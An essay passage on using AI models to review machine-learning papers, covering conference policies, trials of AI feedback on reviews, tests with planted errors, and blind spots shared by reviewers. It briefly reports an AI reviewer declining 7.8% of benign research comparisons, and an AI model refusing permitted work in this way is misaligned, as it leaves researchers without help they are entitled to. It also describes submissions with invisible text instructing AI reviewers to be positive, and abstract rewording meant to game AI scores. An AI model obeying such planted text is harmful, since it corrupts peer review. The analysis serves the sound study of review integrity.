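Expert attacks, automated attacks and mass reproductions by coding agents could all finish within ICML's three-month review, in time to inform its decisions. But reproductions mostly repeat a paper's own tests, so the conference would need new attacks to find out whether a defence holds up. If one in twenty of ICML's 6,552 accepted papers were about safety, and half of those proposed a defence, it would have to test about 160 defences. At eight hours each, the tests would take about 1,300 hours, or two-thirds of one person's working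 year. Finding enough skilled attackers would be harder than paying them.

An unsuccessful day of attacks would be weak evidence that a defence is robust, because AISI's testers needed most of a day to break the stronger of their two systems, and a less experienced attacker might have given up. The conference could still publish the result next to the paper, with the attacker's experience, the hours spent and the methods tried, so that readers could see how hard someone other than the authors had tried to break the defence.

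## AI reviewers

Skilled attackers are scarce, but a language model can read a submission for less than a dollar. Reviewers already use such models, with or without permission, and some conferences run their own. They do so in four different ways:

- **Feedback on a draft review.** A model suggests improvements to what a reviewer has written, and the reviewer decides whether to make them.
- **An extra review.** A model writes a review of its own, which people read alongside the human ones.
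- **An error check.** A model lists possible mistakes in a paper for a person to verify.
- **Unauthorised reviewing.** A reviewer has a model write the review and submits it as their own work, against the conference's rules.

### The rules in 2026

ICML's *LLM Policy* set out two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned them from using language models. Policy B let them use one to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper. If they did, any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow Policy A themselves, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

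ICLR required people to disclose any use of a language model and held authors and reviewers responsible for the result. NeurIPS set up an experiment with reviewers who agreed to take part. For each paper, it randomly assigned the reviewer to work unassisted, use a built-in language model with little guidance, or use it with more structured guidance.

ICML also enforced its ban. According to *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ICML announced on 18 March 2026 that it had rejected about 500 submissions for violations of Policy A. Roughly as many people who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered had broken the policy. ICML deleted all of a person's reviews if a model had apparently written more than half of them. The rejections may deter others, but they removed papers for reasons unrelated to their quality.

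Nobody knows how common unauthorised AI reviewing is. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis that estimated at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews it examined were AI-assisted. That figure can't distinguish reviewers who had a model correct their grammar from those who had it judge the paper.

### Feedback on draft reviews

The best evidence on AI feedback to reviewers comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They divided 11,553 papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews could get feedback. About an hour after a reviewer posted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately sent the reviewer suggestions about vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

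Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The comparison slightly favours the system, because it gave no feedback on reviews that it rated as good enough. But even if reviewers updated none of the reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, they would still have updated 22% of all selected reviews.

Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. The reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average review. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that chance could explain.

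The trial did not measure whether reviewers found more errors, and the system was not designed to help with that. It commented only on points a reviewer had already made. If a reviewer of the imaginary jailbreak paper had written that the evaluation was unconvincing, the system might have prompted the reviewer to say what was missing, but it would not have mentioned the automated judge to a reviewer who hadn't thought of it.

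### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside their human reviews. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it revised its draft. The reviews contained no score or recommendation. They took less than a day to generate and cost less than $1 per paper.

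Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but also 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors and 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

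These are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews were AI-written. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions.

### Finding planted and known errors

Researchers can test error detection more directly by planting mistakes in papers and counting how many a model reports. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints from a single day in July 2026, after the training cut-off of every model they tested. The errors included inconsistent numbers, faulty equations, misquoted citations and contradictions between the abstract and the main text. The table shows the share of errors that each of three models caught when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given 978 lines of detailed instructions.

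| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for a review may therefore get a much weaker check than the same model could provide with the detailed instructions. Those instructions produced a manageable number of false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the 15 unaltered papers, and the researchers' mostly automated checks found 9 of the objections clearly false.

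Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) includes a test on 29 known errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them without a special reviewing system.

AI reviewers also have difficulty noticing missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting sentences. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of those that weren't about planted errors were correct.

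The usual problem in jailbreak papers is that the experiment doesn't support its conclusion. None of these three tests measures whether a model can detect this, but Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Tampered ML*. They summarised experiments from prominent machine learning papers and made a second version of each summary with one design flaw, such as an unfair comparison, an unsuitable measure or leaked test data. The change typically affected 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design, and got credit only if they chose correctly with the two versions shown in both orders.

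The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right on 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Human experts confirmed the intended flaw in an estimated 86% of pairs, so even a perfect reviewer might score only about 90%. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for several models. But a conference reviewer doesn't have a sound version of the paper to compare against. When models scored each design separately, the best one scored the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

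Models often identified the flaw but discounted it, either because they treated common practice as proof that a method was valid or because they preferred the flawed design for being more specific. Telling a model what type of flaw to look for helped considerably on difficult pairs. Even with rubrics written for individual experiments, scoring designs separately was less accurate than comparing them directly.

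Some faults are hard to detect from a paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a checker based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on AI-generated research projects, half of which contained a given fault. The checker was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and experiment logs. Its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80% for data leakage, and from 53.5% to 70% for reporting only the best of several results. A current model would probably do better, but it still couldn't use information that the paper doesn't contain.

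Even with the code and logs, the checker wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had the fault, about 22% of the checker's warnings would be correct. That accuracy could be acceptable for listing things to look into, but not for rejecting papers automatically.

### Which faults in a jailbreak paper a model could find

None of these tests was designed around jailbreak papers, so the following table is inferred from their results and from the faults described in earlier sections.

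| Fault | Visible in the text | Visible in the code, data or responses | Needs a new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of tries | Both numbers, if the authors give them | How many responses per goal the authors really used | The gap when both attacks get equal tries |
| Unchecked judge | The absence of human labels | Responses that the judge may have miscounted | The judge's error rates, from new human labels |
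| Contaminated prompts | The use of an old public benchmark | Duplicates, and overlap with the defence's training data | Success rates on new prompts |
| Static tests | A list of attacks older than the defence | Whether an "adaptive" attack really targets this defence | Whether a new attack gets through |

A current model could probably have caught that the 89% and 31% rates weren't comparable, because the paper reports that one attack got 392 responses per goal and the other got one. But it might have treated the mismatch as normal practice, since papers routinely use the same name for both kinds of rate. Asking the model a direct question, such as how many responses per goal each attack got, would reduce that risk. It would also help reveal omissions, because the model couldn't fill in the answer if the paper didn't give the number.

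From the imaginary paper alone, an AI reviewer could detect that nobody had checked the judge, but not that the judge had miscounted 20 responses. If the reviewer had the responses, it could judge them again. It would make errors too, but people could start by reading the responses on which it and the original judge disagreed.

An AI reviewer could recognise AdvBench by name and find its 24 requests for bomb instructions. Contamination is harder to establish, because usually neither an AI nor a human reviewer can search a company's training data.

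A model could likewise detect that a defence paper tests only old attacks. DataSentinel did test adaptive attacks, so a reviewer would have needed to realise that the detector's design left it open to a different one. No test shows how often models can identify such attacks. They can help with the experiments, though, since AI agents have already rebuilt published attacks in about half an hour per attack.

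Jailbreak papers quote harmful requests, which an AI reviewer may refuse to discuss. Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, even though they came from general machine learning research. Papers on prompt injection may contain working examples, which could steer an AI reviewer even if the authors didn't intend it.

### Manipulation and shared blind spots

Some authors deliberately try to influence AI reviewers. In mid-2025, people discovered submissions with invisible text instructing them to be positive. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious influences on two AI reviewers, using papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, penalised cautious writing and were swayed by confident rebuttals that contained no evidence.

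The penalty for caution would be particularly harmful for papers on defences, because it would favour authors who claim general robustness over those who claim only what their tests support.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording an abstract can raise AI review scores, even when a different model does the reviewing (*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*).

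Models can miss the same errors even without any manipulation. If authors check their draft with a model and correct everything it finds, a reviewer who uses the same model will find few of the remaining errors. In Litvak's test, authors who used the best system would have corrected 71 errors and left 29. Running the same model again found nothing new, but the other systems together could have caught 22 of the 29.

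Using different models therefore catches more errors, but not all of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best set-up caught 71.6% of planted errors and six models together caught 83.3%. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all eleven missed seven out of 100, so some errors are evidently hard for every current model.

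If reviewers all rely on the same AI model, they can miss more flaws as a committee even if each reviewer catches more, because they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw. If they work independently, all three miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they all rely on one model that has a 60% chance of noticing it, they miss it 40% of the time. Their reviews would also agree more, which an area chair could mistake for stronger evidence.

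The same can happen in a jailbreak experiment. If the model that judged the attack's responses also reviews the paper, it will probably repeat many of its earlier mistakes, so its agreement with the reported 65% will be weak evidence that the figure is correct.

### Checks that inform a human decision

These problems are good reasons not to let a model accept or reject papers, but weaker reasons not to give its findings to a person who can check them. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a paper compares 392 tries with one, but might not have noticed it during a three-hour review. The reviewer can also quickly dismiss a false alarm if the model points to the relevant passage. People who examine a specific objection are less affected by a model's bias toward confident writing than people who read its score.

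Reviewers who see an AI report first may check only the issues it lists. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers such a report only after they submit their own reviews. A conference could do the same, and send the authors questions about missing details to answer in their rebuttal. It would do best to use several models, including at least one not used in the paper's experiments.

At AAAI's price, one AI check of all 40,458 papers in ICLR's 2027 round would cost about $40,000. Verifying the AI's objections would be a larger burden. If one paper in twenty is about safety, and a person spends five minutes on each of five objections per paper, verifying the objections to safety papers would take about 840 hours. That is 25 minutes per paper, a small addition to the three hours each reviewer already spends, and the person could use part of that time to read some of the target model's responses.
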